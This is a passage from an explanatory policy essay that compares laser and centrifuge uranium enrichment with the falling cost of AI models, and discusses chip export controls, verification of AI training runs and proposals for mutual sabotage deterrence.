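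In principle, laser light could select one isotope almost perfectly. In practice, excited molecules pass some of their energy to others when they collide, and the collecting step also captures many molecules of the wrong isotope. Even so, each laser stage might separate the isotopes more than a centrifuge does. By the simplest calculation, enriching natural uranium to weapons-grade takes 39 stages if each multiplies the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by 1.2, a low figure for a centrifuge. It would take 11 stages if each doubled the ratio, a hypothetical figure for a laser.

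A plant with fewer stages can still be expensive or large. Its cost also depends on how much gas each stage can handle, how much electricity the lasers use and how often they break.

Most of the favourable figures for laser enrichment come from companies that stand to profit from it. In 2006 a Silex executive said the company's process would be between 1.6 and 16 times as efficient as first-generation centrifuges, according to the physicist Francis Slakey and the economist Linda Cohen, who could not verify the claim. Centrifuges have improved a great deal since the first generation, so at the low end of that range the laser process might be no more efficient than modern centrifuges.

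The physicist Ryan Snyder made the best-known independent estimate in 2016. He modelled a laser plant that could make enough weapons-grade uranium for at least one bomb a year, and found that it might need less space, energy and technical skill than a comparable centrifuge plant, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials (2016). Snyder did not have the SILEX design and worked from published physics, so SILEX may not use the process he modelled.

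| Claim about laser enrichment | What the developers say | Independent evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer stages | Yes | Snyder's model agrees |
| Smaller building | 75% smaller than a centrifuge plant | Snyder's model suggests a smaller one |
| Less electricity | Yes | Snyder's model suggests less |
| Lower cost | Yes | None from a working plant |

### A history of disappointment

The United States spent 27 years and more than $2 billion on its own laser programme before USEC, the private company that had taken over American enrichment, abandoned it in 1999. USEC also supported SILEX, but decided in 2003 that it was too expensive and went back to centrifuges, according to Acton's *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology*. By 2010 more than 20 countries had experimented with laser enrichment, with little success, according to Slakey and Cohen.

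USEC wanted a process that could compete with centrifuges on price, but a state that wants a bomb can accept a much worse one. The secret programmes are therefore a better test than these failures of whether laser enrichment could help a state build weapons.

In 2004 South Korea admitted to the IAEA that its scientists had enriched uranium with lasers in 2000 without declaring it. They had made about 200 milligrams, averaging about 10% uranium-235 and reaching 77% in one experiment. The government said it had not known about the work. A small team had come close to weapons-grade enrichment in a laboratory, but reaching a high level of enrichment with lasers is much easier than producing a useful amount. One significant quantity contains more than a million times as much uranium-235 as the team produced.

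Iran hid its laser work until 2003, when it dismantled the equipment, which was then stored under IAEA monitoring. In February 2010 President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad announced that Iran had laser enrichment technology but would not use it, and the IAEA tried to learn more but failed. The International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, thought the programme was unlikely to be a serious threat, according to Reuters' *New laser technology stirs nuclear bomb proliferation fears*. In 2013 the Institute for Science and International Security suggested, based on satellite images and other public evidence, that the programme might still be active (The National Interest's *Is America About to Launch a New Wave of Nuclear Proliferation?*). Iran worked on both lasers and centrifuges, and built its enrichment industry with centrifuges. Iraq also had a secret laser programme and made more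 progress with centrifuges.

### SILEX gets a second licence

General Electric acquired the rights to SILEX in 2006 and put them into a company called Global Laser Enrichment (GLE). The NRC licensed a GLE plant at Wilmington, North Carolina, in September 2012, but GLE never built it. According to NRC's *Global Laser Enrichment (GLE)*, low uranium prices had removed much of the incentive, and GLE gave up the licence in January 2021 as part of a sale that left Silex with 51% of the company and the Canadian uranium producer Cameco with 49%.

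GLE kept a test plant running at Wilmington and announced in September 2025 that it had completed a large-scale demonstration there. GLE says the technology has reached level 6 of 9 on a readiness scale, which roughly means that a prototype works in realistic conditions. The NRC describes the equipment as an industrial-sized separator. The demonstration was much more than a laboratory experiment, but it does not show whether a full plant would run reliably for years or what it would cost to run.

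GLE completed its application for the Paducah plant in June 2025. It announced the NRC's final environmental statement on 23 October 2026, when its owners still expected the licence in early 2027 (The Vanguard USA's *NRC review backs license for GLE Paducah laser enrichment* (2026)). The NRC finished its review two months ahead of schedule. According to World Nuclear News' *NRC issues licence for world's first commercial laser enrichment plant* (2026), the licence allows the plant to enrich uranium to at most 8% and do up to 6 million SWU a year. The plant will start with depleted uranium from the old diffusion plant next door.

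The plant would cost $1.76 billion, and Cameco has agreed to buy everything it enriches, according to WKMS's *Global Laser Enrichment granted license for first-of-its-kind uranium facility in Paducah* (2026). If that sum pays for all 6 million SWU of licensed annual capacity, it comes to about $290 per SWU, less than half of what Orano expects to pay per SWU for its centrifuge plant in Tennessee. But the license only sets a maximum, so GLE may first build a smaller plant, and builders of new kinds of plant tend to underestimate the cost.

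GLE has begun clearing the site and plans to start construction in 2027, but it has not made a final decision to invest. The US government has committed billions of dollars to three rival projects, at least two of which use centrifuges. The government awarded GLE $28 million in early 2026, according to WKMS's *Kentucky environmental group petitions for federal hearing on GLE's nuclear license request* (2026). In 2022 Gregory Jaczko, a former NRC chairman, doubted that laser enrichment would be ready for the market this decade, and he may still be right.

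### Would a laser plant be harder to find?

Slakey and Cohen warned in *Nature* in 2010 that enrichment plants were becoming so small and cheap that satellites could hardly detect them. NTI's *The Double-Edged Sword of Laser Enrichment* (2026) repeats the warning. It cites a 2016 estimate that a laser plant enriching enough uranium for one bomb a year could be smaller than a basketball court, and contrasts this with commercial centrifuge plants, which often cover tens of thousands of square metres.

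A fairer comparison is with Kemp's cafeteria-sized centrifuge plant, which also makes enough enriched uranium for one bomb a year. It covers about 600 square metres, compared with 420 for a basketball court, and uses so little electricity that even a large percentage cut would save little. Such a building is already hard to recognise in satellite images, and making it smaller would not change that much.

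NTI also suggests that fewer stages could shorten a breakout. But centrifuge plants already adjust so quickly that a laser plant would be faster only if it had more capacity or its stages were easier to rearrange.

The most real danger seems to be that orders for laser enrichment equipment would be harder to spot. Intelligence services and customs officers have spent decades learning to recognize centrifuge parts. CSIS says a laser plant would rely more on lasers and optical parts that hospitals, factories and universities also buy, so an order for them would attract less attention. Robert Shaw, an export control specialist, told The National Interest that much of the equipment for SILEX may have to be custom-made, in which case an order for it would stand out. Either could be right, because outsiders do not know how much the lasers differ from commercial ones.

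Inspectors would also have to learn new methods. According to a 2013 National Interest article on SILEX, the IAEA had described its experience with laser enrichment as very limited, because no declared laser plant was operating under its safeguards. But a SILEX plant would still need uranium hexafluoride, so inspectors could continue to watch mines and conversion plants. They could also take dust samples inside a suspected building if the government let them in.

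### Are lasers harder to build than centrifuges?

Snyder's model suggests that a laser plant might take less technical skill than a centrifuge plant. GLE concluded the opposite in its own assessment and called the greater technical difficulty the biggest barrier to the spread of SILEX. GLE wanted a licence, so it had an interest in saying so, but the International Institute for Strategic Studies also judged lasers harder to master. Even NTI, which is worried about laser enrichment, expects many states would struggle to get the high-powered lasers.

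The development times support GLE's position. The early British and American centrifuge teams needed about 15 months, while SILEX has been in development since the 1990s and has yet to supply a power station. A team that needed only one bomb's worth of uranium would not have to match SILEX on cost or reliability, and it would already know that the process works. This could save years, but the two development times differ by about three decades.

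Kemp told Reuters in 2012 that laser enrichment was "particularly suited for nuclear proliferation", but that nobody yet knew whether SILEX would work. The 2025 demonstration removed much of that doubt, at least for reactor fuel. It is less clear whether the process can make weapons-grade uranium efficiently. The National Interest suggested that SILEX might be too cumbersome at high enrichment, and GLE is licensed to enrich only to 8%.

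### Who should weigh the risk?

The American Physical Society asked the NRC to assess proliferation risk when licensing enrichment plants. Slakey and Cohen argued that the law already allowed this, because the NRC must find that a plant would not harm "the common defense and security". The NRC rejected the request, saying such assessments would not help it decide and that existing rules covered the risk. It took responsibility for how GLE protected classified information and left the rest to other parts of the government.

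Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, was not sure that the risks outweighed the benefits, but he objected that nobody in government had tried to find out. The only assessment by people who knew the process in detail was GLE's. It was reportedly seven pages long, and three of those pages were biographies of its authors.

He also explained why a proper assessment would have been hard. The government would have had to judge whether a profitable plant would inspire other countries to try lasers, whether GLE could protect its secrets for decades, and whether Silex would take the process to another country if the United States refused a licence. Some of these judgments depended on classified information and others on political guesswork.

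A State Department assessment in 1999 favoured bringing SILEX to the United States, where the government could protect it, over letting another country develop it. Olli Heinonen, a former chief inspector at the IAEA, told Reuters that the owners of enrichment technology had become fairly good at keeping secrets since the thefts of the 1970s and 1980s. Slakey and Cohen were less confident, and thought even a delay would be useful because technology tends to reach dangerous states only after industry has proved it. The centrifuge fits this pattern poorly, because it began to spread through Zippe's reports before Urenco existed. Snyder said in Grid's *Russia’s war in Ukraine is boosting laser enrichment of uranium* (2022) that people already knew how laser enrichment worked in principle, so stopping GLE would not have removed the risk.

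Slakey and Cohen calculated that SILEX would save an American household at most 45 cents a month, even on generous assumptions about its cost and the growth of nuclear power. That was a strong argument against SILEX in 2010. Since Russia invaded Ukraine, however, the main case for the plant has been that it would replace Russian supply, a benefit that household savings do not measure. More centrifuges would also replace Russian supply, and there is less doubt about whether they work.

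### Printed parts

Additive manufacturing, or 3D printing, builds an object layer by layer from a digital file. Like laser enrichment, it has raised fears that states could make nuclear equipment without the usual suppliers. Montgomery doubts that printing removes the need for tacit knowledge and expects it to have little net effect on the spread of nuclear weapons.

3D printing and laser enrichment would help different states. A 3D printer might help a government that has a centrifuge design but not the workshops to make the parts. States with good workshops can already make a simple centrifuge without one. Laser enrichment would replace the centrifuge altogether, so a laser plant would lack much of what export controls cover and inspectors look for. Laser enrichment could therefore matter more than printing if it became easy, but states cannot buy a laser enrichment plant the way they can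 already buy a 3D printer.

### What would show that lasers are a cheaper route?

A profitable plant at Paducah would show that lasers can make reactor fuel cheaply on a large scale, but not that they can cheaply enrich enough uranium for a single bomb. If a plant needs an expensive laser system even to enrich a little uranium, laser enrichment would resemble gaseous diffusion, which made sense only for a large producer.

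To change the picture, a laser plant would have to cost less than Kemp's figure of $20 million for a minimal centrifuge plant. Stronger evidence would come from a second team that, without access to GLE's secrets, built a working laser stage in two or three years with equipment any laboratory could order. A test showing that the process still works well above 20% enrichment would also matter. Governments would probably keep such a result secret, especially if it came from a weapons programme.

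A government with access to the design could estimate the size, cost and visibility of a small laser plant without building one. Snyder called in 2016 for a public assessment based on the design data, and CSIS was still calling for a public assessment after the 2025 demonstration. The full assessment would have to stay secret, but the government could at least publish a summary of whether the lasers are specialized enough for export controls to catch. The assessment would be most useful before 2030, while GLE is still the only company close to selling laser-enriched uranium.

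## Is AI getting cheaper in the same way?

The price of a given level of AI performance has recently fallen by a factor of about five to ten a year, much faster than the cost of enrichment ever fell. But the price of the best performance has risen over the same period. AI also differs from enriched uranium in ways that may matter more than how fast prices fall. Models are easy to copy, most of their uses are harmless, companies build them, and there is no agreed level of capability at which they become dangerous.

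### Four costs

The AI model behind a chatbot is a huge set of numbers called parameters. Its developer sets them by training the model on vast amounts of text and other data, which takes a lot of *compute*, or computing power. Each later use of the model takes far less. Customers usually pay by the *token*, a short piece of text that is often a word or part of one.

| Cost | Trend | Nearest equivalent in enrichment |
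|---|---|---|
| Reaching a new capability | Rising | Building the first large diffusion plant |
| Matching an old capability | Falling fast | Building a centrifuge after others have shown that it works |
| Running a model | Falling fast for the same performance, rising for the best | Producing one more SWU |
| Copying a model | Almost nothing | None |

### Running a model

Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, tracked the price per token of the cheapest model that could match a given score on one of six tests. That price fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test and the score, with a median of 50. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and scored about 33% on a set of PhD-level science questions. In December 2024, Microsoft's Phi 4 scored 53% on the same questions for $0.12 per million tokens, about 1/300 of GPT-4's price.

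*The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues at MIT's FutureTech project, found that costs fell much more slowly, by a factor of five to ten a year. They measured how the cost of running a whole test changed between April 2024 and November 2025. Newer *reasoning models* write out long workings before they answer, so they can cost more per question even when their price per token is lower.

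Gundlach and colleagues also suggest that prices may have fallen unusually fast in the technology's first years, before their data begin. But Epoch AI's median rate of decline rose to 200-fold a year when it used only prices since January 2024, which suggests that the fall sped up. Both could be right if the fall slowed during 2025. The MIT estimate is better supported because it uses almost ten times as many models per test, but it is still rough. The price of the highest science scores fell 31-fold a year, while that of the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. The data for a software engineering test were too sparse to show whether prices fell at all.

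*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, or roughly threefold a year on average. The price of the cheaper class of models halved every 1.1 years. These rates are lower, presumably because a cheap model in 2026 is also far better than one in 2020.

Part of the fall in price comes from competition and better chips. To exclude the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at *open-weight models*, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with enough hardware can run them. Many companies sell access to the same open-weight model, which leaves little room for profit. After the group adjusted for cheaper hardware, prices still fell by a factor of about three each year, which it attributes to better algorithms in a broad sense. That figure covers only models that beat earlier ones on price or score.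 Across all the open-weight models in the sample, prices showed no clear fall on the science test.

Developers can also make a model cheaper to run by spending more on training it. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), cutting the compute per use tenfold takes roughly 10 to 100 times as much training compute. Centrifuges similarly shifted enrichment costs from electricity to construction. In both cases, the low price of each additional unit makes the business look easier to enter than it is.

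### Matching an old capability

Anyone who wants their own model and cannot get a copy has to train one. A 2024 study by Ho and colleagues found that the training compute needed for a given level of performance fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts the recent rate at 16 to 60 times a year. For each capability level, it fits a line through the models that had reached that level with the least compute so far. The median slope gives 16 and a weighted average gives 60. Its author forecast a rate of 20 for the following year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

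The estimated rate at which training compute requirements fall depends heavily on which model is the starting point. By Epoch AI's estimates, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 beat GPT-4 on an index of many tests 21 months later, with about a sixth of the training compute. This means the compute needed fell by a factor of less than three per year. But Kimi K2.5, another Chinese model, slightly outscored xAI's Grok 4 less than seven months after Grok 4's release, with about 1/86 of the compute. Epoch AI labels its figure for Grok 4 speculative, and xAI may have used far more compute than it needed.

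In the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic similarly objected that the result came mainly from Grok 3 and one other inefficient model. The author removed both and still got estimates of 16 and 44. The critic withdrew that claim and agreed that threefold was too low, though he thought the higher estimates were probably inflated. Some developers tune their models to do well on popular tests, which can make later models look more capable than they are.

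Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews estimates with error ranges that run from 1.1 to 300 times a year. Its author's best guess is 10, with a range of 2 to 50. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates between about three and four times a year. These are weak support for any single number, because one is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and another is the MIT figure for running models rather than training them.

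Much of the gain may come from better training data, including data that other models produce. In *distillation*, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI cites an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's performance and took 3% of the compute to train. A developer can save this much only after someone else has paid to train the large model. Later centrifuge teams got a similar head start from Zippe's reports.

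Small developers may gain less from new algorithms than large ones. One experiment described by Epoch AI compared the *transformer*, the design behind most current language models, with an older design. The transformer was 6 times as efficient in a small training run and 26 times as efficient in one with 30 times more compute. Both runs were tiny by commercial standards, so the size of the effect in commercial models is uncertain. If the pattern holds, a group with a small budget may not get the savings that a large company reports.

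### Reaching a new capability

The cost of the best performance is rising because each improvement tends to need more compute. Gundlach and colleagues found that running the best available model on a test cost 3 to 18 times more each year. In late 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model on one set of puzzles. About half of the measured progress on the science questions was associated with higher spending, but the share was much smaller for mathematics and software.

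These figures are for running the best models. Companies publish much less about what it costs to develop them, but investment gives a rough idea. The largest cloud computing companies have quadrupled their capital spending since GPT-4 came out in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). That money pays for running models as well as training them, and demand for tokens still appears to be growing much faster than supply.

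Whether the falling cost of matching an earlier AI model matters more than the rising cost of building the best one depends on the danger. A bomb built to a 1945 design would still destroy a city, so a state that wanted one did not have to keep up with American research. If AI models became dangerous at some fixed level of ability, the cost of building one would likewise fall every year after the first company reached that level. But if the danger came from having a better model than everyone else, in a war for example, only those who could afford the rising cost would pose it.

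### Copying a model

A trained model is a computer file. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Running a model that large still takes several expensive chips, but someone who copies it avoids the cost of training.

Many companies keep the parameters of their best models secret and sell access over the internet. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. In the newer estimate, an open-weight model has caught up when the closed model is not clearly better. If the open-weight model has to score higher, the lag is six months.

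The real lag is probably longer. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, which developers cannot tune their models for, and companies sometimes hold back their best closed models. *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, although some private tests may have used poorly run copies of the open-weight models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of furniture assembly from photographs.

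Even a lag of eight months would be shorter than the roughly three years that Union Carbide thought secrecy could add to an industrial country's centrifuge programme. The lag also depends on companies continuing to publish their models. They could stop, though they could not take back the models they had already released.

### Years instead of decades

Centrifuges cut the electricity needed for each SWU about fiftyfold, but almost 70 years passed between the start of the wartime diffusion plant at Oak Ridge and the closure of the last large American one. At the MIT group's rates, the price of a given level of AI performance falls fiftyfold in about two years. If the price fell threefold each year, the same drop would take three and a half years.

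The cost of a minimal plant is a fairer comparison than electricity. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022) reports that separating isotopes took about 60% of the Manhattan Project's budget. Two decades later, many governments could have built a small centrifuge plant. Even if the cost of a minimal plant had fallen a thousandfold in that time, it would have fallen by an average factor of only 1.4 a year.

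The cost of entry to enrichment fell mainly in one step, whereas AI has become cheaper through many changes in chips, data and algorithms, so governments have no single invention to watch for. But good price data cover only a few years, and nobody knows how long prices can keep falling this fast. The Nuclear Suppliers Group took 16 years to close the gap that Pakistan had exploited, and even an AI rule that took four years would arrive after several generations of models.

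### Where the comparison breaks down

A state has to repeat all the uranium enrichment for each new bomb, but copying an AI model takes a few minutes or hours. The copy also works as well as the original, whereas Pakistan's engineers still had years of work to do after they got Khan's stolen drawings. Compute is the closest thing AI has to uranium, because every copy needs chips to run on. But running a model does not use up the chips, and the same chips can do many other jobs.

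Enrichment has one main peaceful use, making reactor fuel, and one main dangerous use, making bombs. People use AI to write software, translate, study and do research, so they would lose far more if a capable model were kept from everybody than if enrichment plants were kept from states that can buy fuel abroad. Misuse of AI can also be harder to recognize. An inspector who finds weapons-grade uranium in a power company's plant knows that something is wrong, but a biologist and a poisoner might ask a model similar questions.

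States build nuclear weapons, while private companies have built most of the leading AI models. Ord warns against using the bomb as a guide to AI for this reason, and because the Manhattan Project took place during a total war. At its peak, the project employed a thousandth of the American population, and it had nothing to sell. An AI company earns money from its models and attracts customers by making them cheaper, which spreads the technology. No company sells weapons-grade uranium to the public. The difference is smaller than it looks, though, because Urenco, which enriches uranium, is also a company, and governments want AI for their armies.

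Physics sets the threshold for a nuclear weapon, and inspectors can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment. AI has no equivalent threshold or measurement. A model's test scores can rise because it has become more capable or because its training data contained the questions. Even an accurate score on science questions does not measure how much harm somebody could do with the model's help. Governments could agree on a limit and still disagree about whether a model had crossed it.

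### What if the bomb had been easy?

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. In his story, the physicist Leo Szilard discovers the method in the 1930s and tries to keep it secret. He cannot persuade colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, and other scientists would find the method anyway. Governments could ban physics research or confiscate glass and batteries, but Bostrom expects many cities to be destroyed first. He concludes that we were lucky nuclear weapons turned out to be hard to make.

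Besides a weapon that is easy to make, Bostrom's argument assumes that police cannot reliably stop small groups, that governments cannot reliably solve global problems together, and that no affordable defence exists. It also assumes that people's motives vary so widely that some would cause mass destruction even if they suffered greatly for it. If all this holds, destruction becomes likely once enough people are able to cause it. Suppose that one in a million of those able to destroy a city would do it. Among 30 governments there would almost certainly be none, but among 100 million people there would be about 100.

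Bostrom also describes "moderately easy nukes", which five semi-skilled people could build in a year, and doubts that even these would devastate civilisation. Cheap centrifuges never made nuclear weapons that easy to build. Kemp's minimal plant needs a larger and more skilled team, and only makes the uranium. Bostrom is more worried about an equally easy biological weapon, because a single release might kill billions.

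The restraint of Sweden or Japan gives little reason to expect the same from the general public if it gains a dangerous ability through AI. A few dozen governments could each weigh sanctions, alliances and the risk of attack, and other governments could monitor them. An open-weight model can have millions of users, some of whom may have nothing to lose.

AI would match the thought experiment only if a widely available model let ordinary people cause mass destruction and defenders could not keep up. A model cannot supply uranium or a laboratory, so physical weapons would still require materials and practical skill. A cyberattack requires much less of both, but defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses in their software, whereas enriched uranium does not protect a city from a bomb.

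## Which restraints on nuclear weapons could work for AI?

Chip export controls and inspections of large data centres look the most useful for AI, because advanced chips are scarce, hard to make and possible to count. These measures would probably delay a determined government by a year or two rather than stop it, since the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling. None of the nuclear restraints deals well with copying, because no government can take back a model once its developer publishes it. Alliances, treaties and norms could still influence governments, but companies also build AI for profit, and anyone can download an open-weight model.

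### Chip export controls

Export controls did much more to hinder states that needed foreign centrifuge parts than states that could make a simple centrifuge themselves. Advanced AI chips are far harder for a state to make itself. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. TSMC needs machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells.

The United States and Britain once held a similar position in uranium. By the end of the Second World War they controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade ore, according to Ord, but this couldn't keep uranium from other countries for long because low-grade ore was so plentiful. Older chips are AI's closest equivalent to low-grade ore, because a developer can make up for weaker chips by using more of them and paying for more electricity.

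American policy on selling chips to China has changed direction several times.

| Date | American rule or decision |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Companies need a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China |
| November 2023 | The requirement extends to Chinese-owned companies in other countries |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, with licences worldwide and a control on the parameters of some closed models. Nobody ever enforces it |
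| January 2026 | Officials start to consider sales of some advanced chips to China case by case |
| November 2026 | Companies need a licence to supply data centres anywhere that rent a lot of compute to Chinese companies |

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, ended its presumption that officials would refuse such chip sales to China. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a company may ship to China at most half as many of a given chip as it ships to American customers. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the rule could allow up to a million chip exports.

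Chinese companies could not buy the best chips, but they appeared to be free to rent time on them abroad (The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026), and data centres in Southeast Asia grew to serve them. Ryan Fedasiuk, a policy researcher, cites a White House statement that the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on servers in Thailand (Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*).

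The new rule, which Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes, took effect on 19 November. A seller must find out who a data centre's customers are, and if the data centre will not say, officials will presume the seller knew it was serving Chinese companies. The rule also requires licences for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials think chips are especially likely to be diverted. Like the nuclear suppliers' rules, it followed a scandal. Days earlier, Nvidia's chief executive had resigned over his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspect of diverting chips to China. He has since been reinstated.

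A licence is required when a data centre provides Chinese companies with more compute than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run of DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, so 750 chips of similar power could have done it in about five months. If the compute needed to train an equally good model falls threefold a year, the same chips could do it in under two months a year later. Officials would then have to keep lowering the threshold to stop the restriction from loosening every year.

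The bureau's authority over compute rentals is also uncertain. It used to advise companies that renting out compute was not an export, and it had asked Congress for a law giving it this power (WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026)). The House of Representatives has passed such a bill (The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026)).

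Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that AI chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, or about a third of China's compute. Nearly 300,000 of these appear in indictments and press investigations. The rest are inferred, but trade records also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded sending only $0.6 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a contractor pleaded guilty in October over a $2.5 billion scheme to send servers with Nvidia chips to China. A co-founder of the server company Super Micro denies the charges against him in the same case.

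Even so, controls have kept China well behind in compute. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including smuggled and rented chips. That is roughly an eighth of the world's supply, so the rest of the world has about seven times as much. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, having a seventh as much delays China by about 21 months. If it falls tenfold a year, the delay is about 10 months. The real delay seems shorter, since the best open-weight models, many of them published by Chinese companies, have trailed the best closed models by less than a year.

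Critics argue that the controls push China to make its own chips, much as strict nuclear controls may have pushed patient governments towards simple centrifuges. China does seem to prefer its own chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that it had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best Nvidia chips it is allowed to buy (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The Wall Street Journal reports that DeepSeek is training its next model on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, according to RedState's *In Major Escalation of AI 'Arms Race,' Chinese Tech Giant Convicted* (2026).

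Huawei is still far behind Nvidia, though. Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, reaches similar figures even with generous assumptions about Huawei's output. Basic centrifuges were good enough to enrich uranium for a bomb, but an AI developer with poor chips needs a great many of them.

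The November rule also removed the Diffusion Rule's control on model parameters. That control would have been hard to enforce, because a thief can send a model abroad without going through customs. Companies can still guard their unpublished models, as Urenco tried to guard its centrifuge designs.

### Checking what chips are used for

IAEA inspectors can count uranium and measure how enriched it is. Chips are just as easy to count, but inspectors cannot tell by looking at a chip what it has computed. Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check this in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would regularly record a digital fingerprint of the model parameters they held, and developers would keep a full record of each large training run. Inspectors would read the fingerprints from a random sample of chips, match them to the declared runs, and repeat short pieces of the training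 to check that the records were genuine. Governments would also track new chips from the factory so that nobody could build a hidden stock.

Inspectors can reduce costs by checking a random sample of chips. If a company secretly uses 1,000 of its 100,000 chips for a forbidden run, checking 300 gives inspectors a 95% chance of picking at least one of the 1,000. If better algorithms let the company do the same work with 100 chips, inspectors have to check about 3,000 for the same chance. Cheaper training therefore makes inspection more expensive, but not immediately impractical.

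Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) concludes that, with enough preparation, checking compliance with an AI agreement would be no harder than problems nuclear inspectors had already managed. That preparation would include finding ways to examine chips without exposing company secrets and starting a limited inspection system that governments could expand later. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker and colleagues describe six methods that could back each other up. Some use security features inside the chips, some use separate monitoring devices, and some rely on people, including whistleblowers. They acknowledge that engineers have yet to build or properly test much of the equipment.

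The case for monitoring is strongest for the largest data centres, which draw hundreds of megawatts and so are about as hard to hide as a gaseous diffusion plant. A cluster of 750 H100s needs only about one megawatt and could sit in an ordinary commercial building. It resembles a small centrifuge plant, which inspectors have rarely found without help from spies or defectors. Tracking chips from the factory would help, but hundreds of thousands have already gone missing.

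Governments may also distrust chip-tracking equipment. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over claims that its chips could be tracked and switched off remotely, which Nvidia denied. American senators are considering a chip-tracking law. A tracker that the United States controls is unlikely to reassure China, so an agreement would need devices that both sides could examine.

Verification could limit who trains new models, but it would do much less to limit who runs existing ones, because running a copy takes far fewer chips than training the model did.

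### Threats of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, argue that the great powers already deter one another from racing for dominance in AI. If one came close to building a system much more capable than people, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could secretly corrupt the training, then attack the data centre's power supply, and finally bomb the data centre itself. The three call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. To keep this deterrence stable, they want governments to explain in advance how they would respond, and to build data centres away from cities.

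Nuclear history gives limited support to the idea that attacking data centres could restrain AI. Air strikes worked best against reactors that were not yet running, and a large data centre is a similar target because it is expensive, easy to see and slow to replace. But Iraq pursued a bigger and more secret weapons programme after the raid on its reactor, and after the attacks on Iran, nobody could say where its enriched uranium was. A trained model is even easier to move than uranium, so a saboteur would have to strike before training finished.

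A government that threatens to sabotage a rival's AI project may not know when to act. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that governments could miss a breakthrough that came from a better algorithm, or attack a harmless project because of bad intelligence. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) also questions whether governments could recognise the right moment or do lasting damage. Under mutual assured destruction, a government retaliates after a nuclear attack that nobody could overlook. To stop an AI project, it would have to start a conflict based on what it thought the AI might soon be able to do.

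Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied that deterrence can work without perfect clarity. That may be true between two governments that each have a few huge data centres. As training gets cheaper, more projects will be able to build equally capable models, and many will be in countries that neither great power wants to bomb. Israel could threaten Iraq's one reactor, but nobody can use such threats to deter millions of people from downloading a model.

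### Access as a reward

American protection gave allies much less reason to want a bomb, and a reliable supply of reactor fuel weakened the case for national enrichment plants. Cullen O'Keefe suggests a similar bargain for AI in *Chips for Peace* (2024), whose title recalls Atoms for Peace, the American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s. The United States and its allies would regulate their own most capable AI, share the benefits with countries that accepted the same rules, and work together to stop other countries from undercutting these efforts.

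Such a reward works best if the supplier can withdraw it. A company that sells access to a model over the internet can cut off a customer at any time, much as a fuel supplier can stop deliveries. It cannot do this once it has given the customer a copy of the model.

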